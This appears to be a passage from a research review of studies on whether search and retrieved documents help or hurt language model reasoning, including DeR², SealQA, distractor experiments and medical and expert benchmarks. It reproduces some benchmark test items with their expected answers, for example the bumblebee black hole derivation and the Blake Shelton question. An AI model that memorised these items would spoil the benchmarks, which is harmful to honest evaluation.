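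The local gap matters more for choosing a language because it directly compares the local language with English. Four commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did better in the local language on most of the cultural questions. For many languages, weaker models did better in English, especially when the local language had little training text, as with Nepali and Telugu. This may be why translation into English helped in MSQA, where the starting score was low, but that is hard to check because Chen and colleagues don't name their models.

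A search query need not be in the same language as the question. A model could read a question in English, search in Malay and answer in English. MSQA's translation experiment seems to have changed both languages at once, so its gain of 0.3 points could reflect poor English search results or the model already having answered the easier questions. Testing the query language separately would mean keeping the question fixed and changing only the language of the query.

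## DeR²: scientific reasoning with and without documents

Most of the questions so far depend on a fact that a web page could supply. A research question in theoretical science usually also needs a derivation, and models can do worse on such questions with documents than without them. The main evidence comes from *DeR² Sandbox* (ByteDance Seed and M-A-P, 2026), which tested 14 models on the same questions with and without scientific papers. On average, the models scored 4.7 points lower with the papers, even though the papers covered every idea the questions required.

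### Four versions of each question

The team hired 81 PhD-level annotators, who wrote questions based on theoretical papers from 2023 to 2025 in physics, mathematics and information technology. For each question they also wrote the answer, the reasoning behind it and a list of "concepts" (the definitions, theorems and methods that the solution needs). They then put together a fixed library with at least one relevant paper per concept, plus distractors on neighbouring topics. Every model therefore gets the same texts, which a live web search cannot guarantee.

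| Condition | What the model gets with the question | Average score, 14 models |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | Nothing | 55.9 |
| Concepts | The annotator's list of concepts | 75.4 |
| Relevant papers | The papers that contain the concepts | 62.9 |
| Full set | The relevant papers and the distractors | 51.2 |

Giving the models the concepts raises the average by 19.5 points, which is roughly what they lose by not knowing (or not thinking of) the right ideas. They still lose almost 25 points with the full list, mostly through failures of reasoning. Replacing the list with the papers lowers the average by 12.5 points, because the model now has to find the ideas in long texts and turn them into steps it can carry out. Adding distractors lowers it by another 11.7 points.

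Two of these conditions are forms of oracle retrieval. Even the weaker one, which provides only the relevant papers, scores 7 points higher than no documents. Adding distractors to those papers lowers the score below the no-document score.

### Twelve models lost and two gained

The averages hide a split between the models. Here are six of the fourteen:

| Model | Question only | Relevant papers | Full set | Effect of distractors | Full set minus question only |
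|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 65.8 | 71.4 | 71.1 | −0.3 | +5.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.5 | 64.8 | 66.0 | +1.2 | +5.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 59.8 | 66.9 | 57.0 | −9.9 | −2.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.2 | 68.3 | 53.7 | −14.6 | −10.5 |
| Qwen3-Max | 53.2 | 61.1 | 41.8 | −19.3 | −11.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 49.3 | 52.0 | 40.0 | −12.0 | −9.3 |

All 14 models scored 2.7 to 12.6 points higher with the relevant papers than with no documents. Adding distractors lowered twelve models' scores by 9.9 to 19.3 points but had essentially no effect on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Only those two scored higher with the full set than without documents.

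The count of twelve out of fourteen slightly overstates the harm, because five of those losses could easily be chance. One was 0.3 points and four were between 2.0 and 3.2. The other seven were more than 7 points each, which is harder to attribute to chance.

Models that did well without documents could still do worse with them. Gemini 3 Pro had the second-highest score on the questions alone. If the scores are shares of correct answers, then with the full set of documents it must have failed at least 16% of the questions it had answered correctly without them. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash did no worse with the full set. The ability to ignore a useless paper therefore seems partly separate from knowledge, and newer models may have more of it. All fourteen models tested date from 2025.

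### A black hole question, worked through

One question concerns "bumblebee" gravity, a variant of Einstein's theory in which a field fills empty space and picks out a preferred direction. The task is to find A(r), the function that determines how fast a clock runs at distance r from the centre, given the form of this field around a black hole and the presence of an outside matter field.

According to the annotator's concepts, the matter field is an electromagnetic field from a charge q, and a parameter ℓ measures the strength of the bumblebee effect. The field equations tie the other unknown function in the problem to A, and what remains simplifies to

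A″ + 2A′/r = 4(1 + ℓ)q² / ((2 + ℓ)r⁴)

With no charge, the right side is zero and A = 1 − 2M/r solves the equation, where M is the mass of the black hole. This is the textbook solution for an ordinary black hole. A charge adds a term of the form k/r². Putting that term into the left side gives 2k/r⁴, so k has to be 2(1 + ℓ)q²/(2 + ℓ), and the full answer is

A(r) = 1 − 2M/r + 2(1 + ℓ)q² / ((2 + ℓ)r²)

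Gemini 3 Pro, given the full set of papers, answered 1 − 2M/r. It had opened a well-known paper on black holes in bumblebee gravity that covers only the case without matter. The text it received lacked the derivation, so it took A(r) from a later equation for the time light takes to pass the black hole. The paper matched the topic and gave a simple formula, and the model ignored the one condition in the question that the formula didn't meet.

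The question is also a little unfair because it doesn't specify that the matter field is electromagnetic. A model that hasn't seen the right paper would have to guess this, however well it reasons.

### Three ways the reasoning broke down

DeR² describes a failure called "reasoning mode switching". A model that could have solved the problem from its own knowledge abandons that reasoning when given documents, then fails to build a sound argument from them. The evidence is that scores drop when models receive the full document set instead of the question alone.

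The instructions also changed between those conditions, which is a second possible explanation for the drop. The question-only prompt asked only for step-by-step reasoning and an answer. The prompt with papers told the model to open files one at a time through a tool, explain how the files supported each claim, and not guess. A model following these instructions might well abandon a correct derivation because it had no paper to cite for it. Running the document conditions with a prompt that allows the model to rely on its own knowledge would show how much of the 4.7 points comes from the wording. The wording can't explain the harm from distractors, because the prompt was the same with and without them.

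Models can also name the right method but fail to carry it out. One question asks how many equations a particular construction in algebraic geometry produces for three given permutations (reorderings of the numbers 1 to 4). DeepSeek-V3.1's prompt included the relevant concepts and the rule for the number of equations. The model named the construction correctly, then made up a shortcut. It counted the places in each permutation where a larger number is followed by a smaller one, added the three counts (2, 1 and 1), and answered 4. The correct answer is 7. A search engine could not have fixed this error, because the method was already in the prompt.

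The last failure is in coordinating concepts. A model uses some of the concepts it needs and leaves out others, applies them in the wrong order, or loses track of an intermediate result. Scores fell as the number of required concepts rose, even when the model had the complete list.

The team also measured how many of the needed concepts appeared in the reasoning of five models. The share was about 28% whether the models had no documents, the relevant papers or the full set, and 69% when the prompt listed the concepts. Scores rose by 6 or 7 points with the relevant papers, although the models apparently did not use more of the needed concepts. The papers may have helped in other ways, such as by letting a model copy a result without the argument behind it. Or the measure may be too crude to detect a difference, since a language model did the matching.

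The breakdown of errors by type is less useful because its counts don't compare well across conditions. The team reports sampling 50 wrong answers per model and condition, but the labels for the concepts condition add up to only about 22 per model, so some samples must have been smaller than others.

### Weak points in the design

The reading tool cut long papers to 30,000 characters, perhaps ten pages, by removing the middle, which is where a theoretical paper has its derivations. In the black hole example, the cut removed the derivation Gemini was looking for. The 12.5-point gap between results with the concepts and results with the relevant papers therefore reflects both the models' trouble extracting ideas from a text and the absence of ideas that had been cut. Whole papers would probably have brought a larger gain than 7 points.

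DeR² screened its questions to ensure that models could not answer them from memory. It kept a question only if a model failed it three times without help and then solved it when given the concepts. But the screening used older models, and the 14 tested models scored 56% with no documents. Some of that score comes from progress in the models. Some may be luck, because a model that fails three times can still succeed on the fourth, and partial credit could account for more.

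This matters for the main result because the search gain shrinks as closed-book accuracy rises. On questions the models really could not answer alone, the same papers might have produced a net gain even with the distractors. DeR² is good evidence that distractors damage reasoning, but weaker evidence that models generally answer research-level questions better without documents.

A single language model graded the answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. Its instructions were to consider the quality of the reasoning as well as the final answer, and to give full marks only to answers that made proper use of "all necessary concepts". The judge saw the annotator's list of these concepts. A tested model with the same list in its prompt would naturally repeat it, which could raise the score in the concepts condition even if the answers were no more correct. This should affect the comparison between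 relevant papers and the full set less, because neither prompt contained the list.

### Does length alone do harm?

The full set of documents contains misleading material and is also longer than the relevant papers alone. DeR² has no condition that adds the same amount of harmless text, so it cannot separate the effect of misleading content from the effect of length.

Du, Tian and colleagues reported in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (October 2025) that a longer context by itself lowers accuracy. They split short problems in maths, coding and general knowledge into the information and the question, and put filler between the two. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, the open model Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 problems from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, word for word, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2 points.

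They then tried to remove all distraction. In one version they used blank space as the filler, and in another they masked the filler, so the model could not attend to it although it still took up its place in the sequence. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama lost 21.1 points on MMLU and 19.6 on school maths problems. Blank space hurt larger commercial models much less. GPT-4o lost 7 points on the maths problems and 1 on MMLU, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6 on the maths problems.

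Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes this interpretation. Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in up to 32,000 tokens of text and asked small open models for the code. One of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was right 96% to 99% of the time when the filler was random words, random numbers or a repeated sentence. When Liu masked the same filler, accuracy fell to about 50%. The masking itself therefore did the harm, probably because it leaves a kind of long gap in the sequence that models never see in training. Unmasked filler did lower accuracy, to between 11% and 21%, when it consisted of similar, competing sentences, some of which gave the river a different code.

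This suggests that length alone does not make models worse at looking things up, at least in one small model. It is weaker evidence about reasoning. On MMLU, Liu found that 4,000 tokens of neutral text lowered the same small model's accuracy by less than 2 points, while blank space lowered it by 23, so blank space is also an unusual input. Liu did not test longer visible filler on MMLU, and the essays that Du and colleagues used were ordinary English.

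A test on newer models suggests that irrelevant text does affect reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) put a long excerpt from Shakespeare's plays in front of 400 olympiad-level maths problems.

| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | Reasoning tokens after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
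| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |

The plays didn't seem to confuse any of the models. In the traces the researchers read, the models noted that the plays were irrelevant and moved on. But they reasoned for less time, mostly because they did less checking. In one model, the reasoning up to the first candidate answer shrank by 12% and the reasoning after it by 36%.

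To test whether the plays caused this, the researchers took nearly finished reasoning, removed the last 64 tokens and let the model continue with or without the plays in its prompt. With 16,000 tokens of plays, the model finished reasoning within the next 64 tokens 46% of the time, compared with 21% without them. It also wrote "wait" about half as often with the plays. The reasoning up to that point was identical, so the plays must have caused the difference.

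Most of the accuracy loss was on the medium and hard problems, where checking presumably matters most. This may partly explain the results in DeR², whose questions need several steps. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the two models that distractors didn't hurt in DeR², was also the least affected here, and it lost no accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions.

### Distractors written to mislead

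Text on the same topic usually does more damage than text from Shakespeare. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added a single distractor to questions from eleven existing tests. The distractor was a random document, an unrelated chat, or an on-topic text that a language model wrote for that question and the researchers checked to make sure it didn't help. Three of the tests measure reasoning: GPQA (graduate-level science), AIME (competition maths) and BBEH Mini (a mixed set of hard reasoning puzzles).

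| Model and test | No distractor | Random document | On-topic distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPQA | 84.4 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AIME | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, BBEH Mini | 70.2 | 66.3 | 35.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 81.6 | 76.5 | 76.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME | 76.0 | 69.8 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, BBEH Mini | 55.3 | 50.4 | 39.6 |

The on-topic texts halved Gemini's score on the puzzles and lowered DeepSeek-R1's maths score almost as much, but on some of the other tests they did no more harm than a random document. A text written to resemble the question is probably more misleading than most of what a search engine returns, so these results are closer to worst cases than to typical ones. The drop of "up to 80%" that Lee and colleagues emphasize is for the weakest of the seven models, which has 8 billion parameters. It also comes from a harmonic mean over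 all the tests, which one very low score can pull down almost by itself.

Lee and colleagues also gave models tools and a multi-step plan, as in a typical search agent. This improved results on clean questions, but on noisy ones the results were worse than the plain model's. They suggest that an agent treats whatever its tools return as evidence, so misleading information from an early step carries over into later ones.

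Training can reduce the harm from distractors. The small model Qwen3-4B scored 20.8% on GPQA with on-topic distractors. Training that rewarded only correct answers raised this to 29.5%, and adding a reward for picking out the helpful information in the prompt raised it to 36.8%.

### Why a few distractors do most of the damage

In DeR², scores fell nonlinearly as the number of distractors grew. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) studied the shape of this decline by keeping the prompt length fixed and varying only the share of misleading text. They used fact questions, including some from PopQA, and gave the model one passage with the answer. The rest of the prompt, up to 128,000 tokens, mixed harmless filler with distractors. In one typical case, with Qwen2.5-7B, the first 10% of distractors accounted for 58% of the total decline.

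Their explanation is the way models distribute attention. A model gives each passage a score s, and the passage's share of attention is proportional to e^s. Suppose the passage with the answer scores 9, an on-topic distractor 8 and a harmless passage 1. With 100 harmless passages, the answer's share is

e⁹ / (e⁹ + 100e¹) = 97%

The share drops to 21% if ten of the hundred are on-topic distractors, and to 3% if all of them are. The first ten cause about four-fifths of the total drop, so a filter that removes half of a hundred distractors would hardly help. Gao and colleagues likewise found that filtering helped mainly by shortening the prompt, unless it removed nearly all the on-topic distractors.

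Liu's measurements support this account, since the attention a model still gave to the right sentence predicted errors far better than prompt length did. But both studies used open models and questions whose answer was in a single passage. GPT-5.2 lost only 0.3 points when given a library with many distractors, so a strong model must be able to avoid the problem somehow. In DeR² it may have done so by choosing which files to open, because the models read the papers one at a time and did not have to read them all.

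### Searching only at the point of doubt

If documents disturb a model's reasoning, a system could search only when the model gets stuck. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) presents such a system, REALM-Retrieve. It splits the model's reasoning into steps and estimates after each one how unsure the model is, based on the model's stated confidence, how well the document collection covers the names in the step, and whether the model continues the same way on repeated attempts. A small trained program then decides whether to search.

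The test questions require joining two to four facts from Wikipedia. The scores below are F1 scores, which give partial credit when an answer overlaps with the expected one. The model is a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

| Method, on the MuSiQue questions | F1 | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 48.7 | 0 |
| One search before reasoning | 59.4 | 1.0 |
| A search after every sentence | 65.4 | 3.4 |
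| REALM-Retrieve | 71.2 | 1.8 |
| Searches at random steps | 62.7 | 1.8 |

In the last row, the same number of searches at random moments gave a score 8.5 points lower, so timing matters a good deal. Guo and colleagues examined 847 failures and traced 31% to searches that interrupted the model while it was still trying out approaches, which resembles the mode switching in DeR². Another 43% occurred because the collection lacked the needed information, so a search could only add noise.

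REALM-Retrieve did worse than a single search on 12% of the questions, mostly easy ones, and it needed about 20,000 training examples. The model mainly lacked facts on the questions tested, so even the simplest retrieval gained more than 10 points. Nobody has shown that better-timed retrieval would help on problems like those in DeR², where a model may be given the right paper and still fail to carry out the method.

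## SealQA: questions whose search results conflict

The distractors in DeR² were on topic but useless. A search engine can also return pages that give a definite but wrong answer because they are out of date, cover a different period or repeat a common mistake. For *SEALQA*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote 254 factual questions designed to bring up such pages. Most of the models they tested still did better with search, but DeepSeek-R1 lost at least half of its correct answers.

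### How the team wrote the questions

Six language-technology researchers worked on the set for eight months. They spent over an hour on each question and kept revising it until several models failed it repeatedly. Every question has a single answer that at least one web page supports, but searching Google for it returns misleading results. The researchers labelled 144 questions "conflicting", because the results mix right and wrong answers, and 110 "unhelpful", because no result has the right one.

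The full set of questions is called Seal-Hard. Its most difficult part, Seal-0, has 111 questions that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, their mini versions and Llama 4 Scout all got wrong in 10 to 15 attempts, with and without browsing. GPT-4.1's score of zero on Seal-0 therefore only reflects how the team picked the questions. A third version, LongSeal, includes in the prompt one page with the answer and many misleading ones.

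Some expected answers are disputable. One question asks how many offices Google has opened across Asia-Pacific, Africa and the Middle East since January 2022. The expected answer is 11, the difference between two totals on Wikipedia, 34 and 23. This is correct only if Google closed no offices in the meantime.

### A wrong answer traced to its search results

One question asks how many times Blake Shelton won as a coach on the American talent show *The Voice* between 2015 and his departure in 2023. The answer is five, but most pages give his overall total of nine wins.

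In *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 this question and recorded what it read. Using the search service Brave, the model searched once and opened no pages. One search excerpt listed the five winning seasons in the right period, but the excerpts around it repeated the nine career wins, and the model answered nine. It gave the same answer with two other services, Tavily and Firecrawl.

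The pages were accurate, but the model took the answer to a more common question with nearly the same wording. It made the same mistake when asked which two countries share the longest continuous border. The top result gave Canada and the United States, whose border is longer in total but includes a separate stretch along Alaska. Lower results kept the word "continuous" and gave the correct answer, Kazakhstan and Russia. In the tests by Pham and colleagues, GPT-5 also answered Canada and the United States, without searching, because it classified the fact as too stable to need checking.

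### Accuracy with and without search

The table gives results on Seal-Hard. "Built-in" means ChatGPT's own search, which OpenAI trained its models to use. "Pasted" means Google results added to the prompt using a method called FreshPrompt.

| Model | Search | Without search | With search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Built-in | 37.8% | 63.8% | +26.0 points |
| GPT-5 mini | Built-in | 16.9% | 60.2% | +43.3 points |
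| o3 | Built-in | not run | 32.7% | unknown |
| GPT-4.1 | Built-in | 15.0% | 20.5% | +5.5 points |
| GPT-4.1 | Pasted | 15.0% | 14.6% | −0.4 points |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Built-in | 13.8% | 11.8% | −2.0 points |
| Qwen3-235B | Pasted | 4.3% | 11.4% | +7.1 points |
| o3-mini | Pasted | 12.6% | 14.2% | +1.6 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Pasted | 22.4% | 11.0% | −11.4 points |

Pham and colleagues tested GPT-5 after publishing the questions and answers online, and they could not prevent it from finding them when it searched. This does not affect its score without search, because its training data end in September 2024, before the set came out.

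### Built-in search and pasted results

OpenAI's o3, searching within ChatGPT, scored almost twice as high as the best model with pasted results (16.9%). But these are different models, and without a no-search score for o3, we can't tell how much of its lead came from search. GPT-4.1 was tested both ways, and it got 52 questions right with built-in search and 37 with pasted results. That difference of 6 percentage points is about two or three standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance.

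FreshPrompt, which pastes search results into the prompt, is at a disadvantage on this test because it searches for the question directly, and the question writers made sure that such a search would mislead. A model with its own search tool can reword the query or search again. Self-Ask, which splits a question into smaller ones before searching, generally did better than FreshPrompt, but like FreshPrompt it lowered the scores of DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini.

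Being able to search again is at most part of the explanation. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) let two models use several search tools and write their own queries. The scores are for the 64 Seal-Hard questions whose answers change within a year.

| Search tool | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.7% | 3.1% |
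| DuckDuckGo | 25.0% | 15.6% |
| Tavily | 31.2% | 25.0% |
| Anthropic's search | 31.2% | 35.9% |
| OpenAI's search | 54.7% | 32.8% |

GPT-5.4 gained 25 points from OpenAI's search and almost nothing from the other search tools, while Qwen improved with every tool. Selvam and Ghosh also found that GPT-5.4 scored low with outside services, answering 25 or 26 of 100 Seal-Hard questions correctly with each. GPT-5.4 may do better with OpenAI's search because it was trained with it, or because that tool gives it more than the plain list of results that Hu and colleagues passed to Qwen.

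### Which models the results misled

DeepSeek-R1 answered 57 questions correctly without search and 28 with pasted results, so its damage rate was at least 51%. Its accuracy fell from 35.6% to 14.8% on questions about events before 2024, but rose from zero to 5.4% on questions about 2025. GPT-4.1 showed a milder version of this pattern with built-in search. Its accuracy fell from 21.5% to 17.7% on facts that never change and rose from 1.6% to 17.2% on facts that change fast. GPT-5 improved on both kinds of fact. A later version of DeepSeek-R1, from May 2025, lost only 4 percentage points overall.

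Pham and colleagues call o3-mini highly vulnerable too, but their figures for it disagree. The main results show a gain of 1.6 points with pasted search results, the breakdown by question type adds up to a loss of 1.2, and a third table shows a loss of 2.4. Chance could produce any of these changes. On Seal-0, its accuracy fell from 3.6% to 1.8%, a difference of two questions.

### Does longer reasoning make the errors worse?

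Pham and colleagues also ran OpenAI's reasoning models on Seal-0 at three levels of reasoning effort.

| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 11.7% | 17.1% | 14.4% |
| o4-mini | 6.3% | 5.4% | 4.5% |
| o3-mini | 1.8% | 2.7% | 1.8% |

The researchers conjecture that longer reasoning over noisy results amplifies misleading text. These scores are weak evidence for that. Of the 111 questions, o3 got 13, 19 and 16 right, and o4-mini got 7, 6 and 5. Answers also vary between attempts. At medium effort, o4-mini's accuracy rose from 5.4% to 16.2% when the researchers counted a question as right if any of five attempts succeeded.

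Testing the conjecture requires running the same model at low and high effort, each with and without search. If bad search results make long reasoning harmful, extra effort should help less with search than without it. Pham and colleagues don't report the runs without search for these models. Hu and colleagues ran all four combinations on the 64 fast-changing questions.

| Model | No search, lower effort | No search, high effort | Search, lower effort | Search, high effort |
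|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10.9% | 29.7% | 26.6% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2% | 18.8% | 20.3% | 43.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% | 15.6% | 35.9% | 56.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 6.2% | 15.6% | 23.4% | 35.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.4% | 12.5% | 21.9% | 35.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.9% | 15.6% | 35.9% | 32.8% |

Five of the six models gained more from high effort with search than without it, the opposite of what the conjecture predicts. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with search at high effort, but only by two questions.

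This doesn't quite settle the matter. At the lower setting GPT-5.4 wrote only about 17 tokens per question without search, so it hardly reasoned at all. Comparing almost no reasoning with a lot could miss a peak in between. High effort also changed what the models read. Across the 144 questions in the full study, GPT-5.4 read four times as much text at high effort with search. A stricter test would give a model the same bad pages each time and vary only how long it reasons.

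### Scores from 2026

In *Web$hell*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Luna on all of Seal-Hard with four ways of reading the web, and it scored between 64.6% and 72.0%. They blocked pages that contained the answer key, so leaked answers probably don't explain these scores. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 ranks first on LLM Stats' *Seal-0* leaderboard with 57.4%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 in the original tests. Pham and colleagues report that the makers of Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi have used the benchmark, so developers may now be tuning for it.

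Five graduate researchers who could search Google freely averaged 38.8% on a sample of 50 Seal-Hard questions, with a limit of 15 minutes each. The best of them scored 64.0%. The strongest models do at least as well, but they still miss more than a quarter of Seal-Hard questions and nearly half of the fast-changing ones.

Some of those misses come from errors in the answer key. Hu and colleagues checked by hand the answers marked wrong, and in 76% of the cases where the key was wrong, the correct answer had changed since the key was written. They kept the old answers for scoring.

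### Judging pages and finding more of them

To find out why models fail, Hu and colleagues took questions that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had got wrong and ran them again with only the pages that support the answer. If the model now succeeded, they put the other search results back and ran the question once more. If it then failed, the other results had distracted it. For GPT-5.4, 89% of the failures involved a mistake in using the pages and 28% a mistake in finding them, with some involving both. For Gemini, the figures were 100% and 23%. These samples are small. The percentages and significance tests imply 18 failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini.

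They then fixed the pages in the prompt and varied the kind of misleading text. These are GPT-5.4 mini's scores on all 144 questions.

| Pages in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Supporting pages only | 70.8% |
| With outdated pages | 64.6% |
| With outdated pages and others that miss a condition in the question | 55.6% |
| With fake pages as well, web addresses visible | 43.1% |
| With fake pages as well, web addresses hidden | 34.0% |

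The amount of text was similar in all the tests with misleading pages. Outdated pages did little harm, and on the SealQA questions accuracy was about the same with 5 of them as with 20. Pages that missed a condition, like those with Shelton's career total, did more harm. The models also relied heavily on labels. Swapping the web addresses of true and fake pages without changing the text lowered accuracy by 23.6 points. When the researchers had the model judge each page before answering, accuracy with the fake pages rose from 43.1% to 57.6%, but it didn't improve when all the misleading pages were real.

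Weaker search services still often fail to find the right page. Selvam and Ghosh used a second model to judge whether the text GPT-5.4 had seen supported the correct answer. It did for only 19 to 33 of the 100 questions, depending on the search service. Better search would have helped in that study, whereas the models Hu and colleagues tested usually had the right page but relied on a different one.

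In LongSeal, when the right page came first in the prompt, increasing the number of misleading pages from 12 to 30 lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 24.0% to 3.9% and GPT-4.1 mini's from 32.7% to 29.5%. Kim and colleagues added up to 400 irrelevant pages to a store that GPT-5.6 Luna could search, and the model's accuracy barely changed, presumably because it opened only the pages it chose.

A longer search can help if the model uses it to check one source against another. *EvoSkill* (2026) describes a system that writes instructions for an AI agent based on its past failures. For Seal-0, the system wrote a rule to consider other readings of the question's terms, verify the answer in several sources and check that nothing is missing before answering. With this rule, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 26.6% to 38.7%. The researchers did not test the parts of the rule separately, so the gain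 could have come from the extra pages, the checking or the closer reading of the question.

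## Expert questions and numerical estimates

Unlike the questions in SealQA, many questions have no single answer that a web page could supply. Examples include requests for an estimate of an unpublished quantity or for several paragraphs of medical advice. Three tests from 2026 cover estimates, advice and hard exam questions on subjects that models already know a lot about. Search made the estimates worse, left the advice about the same, and raised exam scores by 1.5 to 5.2 points.

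### Estimating figures that nobody has published

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked models to estimate population statistics, such as the percentage of people in Germany who are extremely high in conscientiousness, a trait that a common personality test measures. The models had to give a best estimate and a range they were 95% sure contained the true value. Other questions cover Americans' health (from the government survey NHANES), blood pressure, diabetes and obesity by country (from the research network NCD-RisC), and jobs and salaries (from the website Glassdoor). The researchers calculated the answers from raw data and chose statistics that published sources don't give in the same form, so a model has to build its estimate from related knowledge.

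The search test used 25 questions from each of the four sources, with the models set to low reasoning effort. Each model could run up to five searches with its developer's own tool. The estimate made with search beat the one made without it only 39.8% of the time (p = 0.009).

| Model | Median error without search, full test (% of true value) | Change in median error with search | p |
|---|---|---|---|
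| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.9 | +77% | 0.006 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.1 | not significant | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.6 | −53% | 0.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.6 | +140% | 0.017 |

Hobor and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that search disrupts models that already know a subject well and modestly helps those that don't. Gemini 3 Pro fits, since it was the most accurate of the four without search and search made it worse. But Claude Sonnet, which search harmed most, was the least accurate on the full test, and Gemini 3 Flash was fairly accurate but did not change significantly with search. The researchers instead call GPT-5.2 the weakest of the four, perhaps because their search test used a smaller set of questions and measured absolute errors.

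The results by topic are just as mixed. Estimates made with search beat those made without it 47% of the time on the country health figures, 44% on jobs, 38% on personality and 25% on the American health survey. Search therefore did the most harm on the topics where the models had done best and worst without it, judged by how often they beat a constant guess of 50%. They had done best on personality and worst on the American survey.

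The test is also small, and Hobor and colleagues call it preliminary. They planned to test six models but report results for only four. GPT-5.2's apparent gain comes from 32 of a possible 100 questions, probably because the model often failed to give a usable number in one of the two runs. The researchers don't explain how they counted ties, and counting them as losses for search would lower the 39.8%. The low effort setting may also have limited what search could add, as it did for most of the models Hu and colleagues tested.

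### Advice about pancreatic cancer

*PanCanBench* (Zhao, Damle and colleagues, 2026) contains 282 questions that patients and relatives had asked the help line of the Pancreatic Cancer Action Network, an American nonprofit. For each question, doctors training in oncology wrote a scoring list to award points for what a good answer should include and deduct points for misleading statements. GPT-5 graded the answers and agreed with two of the doctors about as often as they agreed with each other.

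The search comparison appears to cover only the 40 questions whose scoring lists require references. With search, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score went from 66.8% to 63.9% (p = 0.25) and GPT-5's from 73.8% to 72.8% (p = 0.65). Judging by the p-values, the true change could be anywhere from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of 2 for Gemini, and from a loss of 5 to a gain of 3 for GPT-5. Search is therefore unlikely to have a large benefit, but these results don't establish that it did harm.

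These 40 questions should favour search, because a model without it must recall references from memory. But in a sample question about studies of high-dose vitamin C alongside chemotherapy, only 14 of the 44 points are for describing and citing recent trials. Most of the rest are for things a model may well already know, such as possible side effects and the fact that US regulators have not approved the treatment. Telling the patient to consult an oncologist is worth 10 points, as much as mentioning the trials and giving identifiable citations together, so an answer that adds the trials and citations but omits this advice scores no higher.

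Zhao and colleagues found that this kind of loss happens. When asked about clinical trials, one model correctly described the phases of a trial without search but left them out with search. They suggest that outside text can "crowd out" what a model knows, but they didn't count how often this happened or measure how many points a model would leave out by chance if it answered a second time without search.

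*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence of omissions, although its models read passages from a fixed collection instead of searching the web. The researchers listed 1,924 facts that good answers to 200 medical questions must contain, and medical experts checked which of these appeared in the retrieved passages and which in the answers. The passages lacked 59% of the facts. Llama-3.1-8B's answers included 46.7% of these missing facts without the passages and 39.4% with them. GPT-4o's share fell from 58.1% to 56.4%, which could be chance. Llama evidently left out facts that it could supply without the passages, perhaps because it treated them as the limit of what belonged in the answer.

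### KINA: expert questions with ten options

*Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces KINA, a test of 899 questions from 261 academic fields. Each question has ten options, so random guessing scores 10%. The options are often different combinations of statements that may be true or false. Experts based the questions on published work, and the team kept only those that at least three of five leading models had failed. The team distributes the questions encrypted, so a model is unlikely to find the answer key by searching.

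Four models took the test with and without their developers' search tools, with no limit on the number of searches. GPT-5.4 ran at two levels of reasoning effort, which makes five comparisons.

| Model | Without search | With search | Gain | Wrong answers corrected, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.17% | 58.34% | +5.17 points | 11% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.52% | 43.66% | +4.14 points | 7% |
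| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.92% | 52.53% | +2.61 points | 5% |
| GPT-5.4, medium effort | 48.55% | 50.33% | +1.78 points | 3% |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 48.86% | 50.36% | +1.50 points | 3% |

Jin and colleagues warn that a test of this size can't reliably separate scores less than about 2 points apart, so GPT-5.4 may have gained nothing. The weakest and strongest models gained the most, and they suggest that search fills gaps in the weakest model's knowledge and lets the strongest model check its reasoning against evidence. They acknowledge that four models are too few to establish this. Gemini's lead could equally come from Google's search engine.

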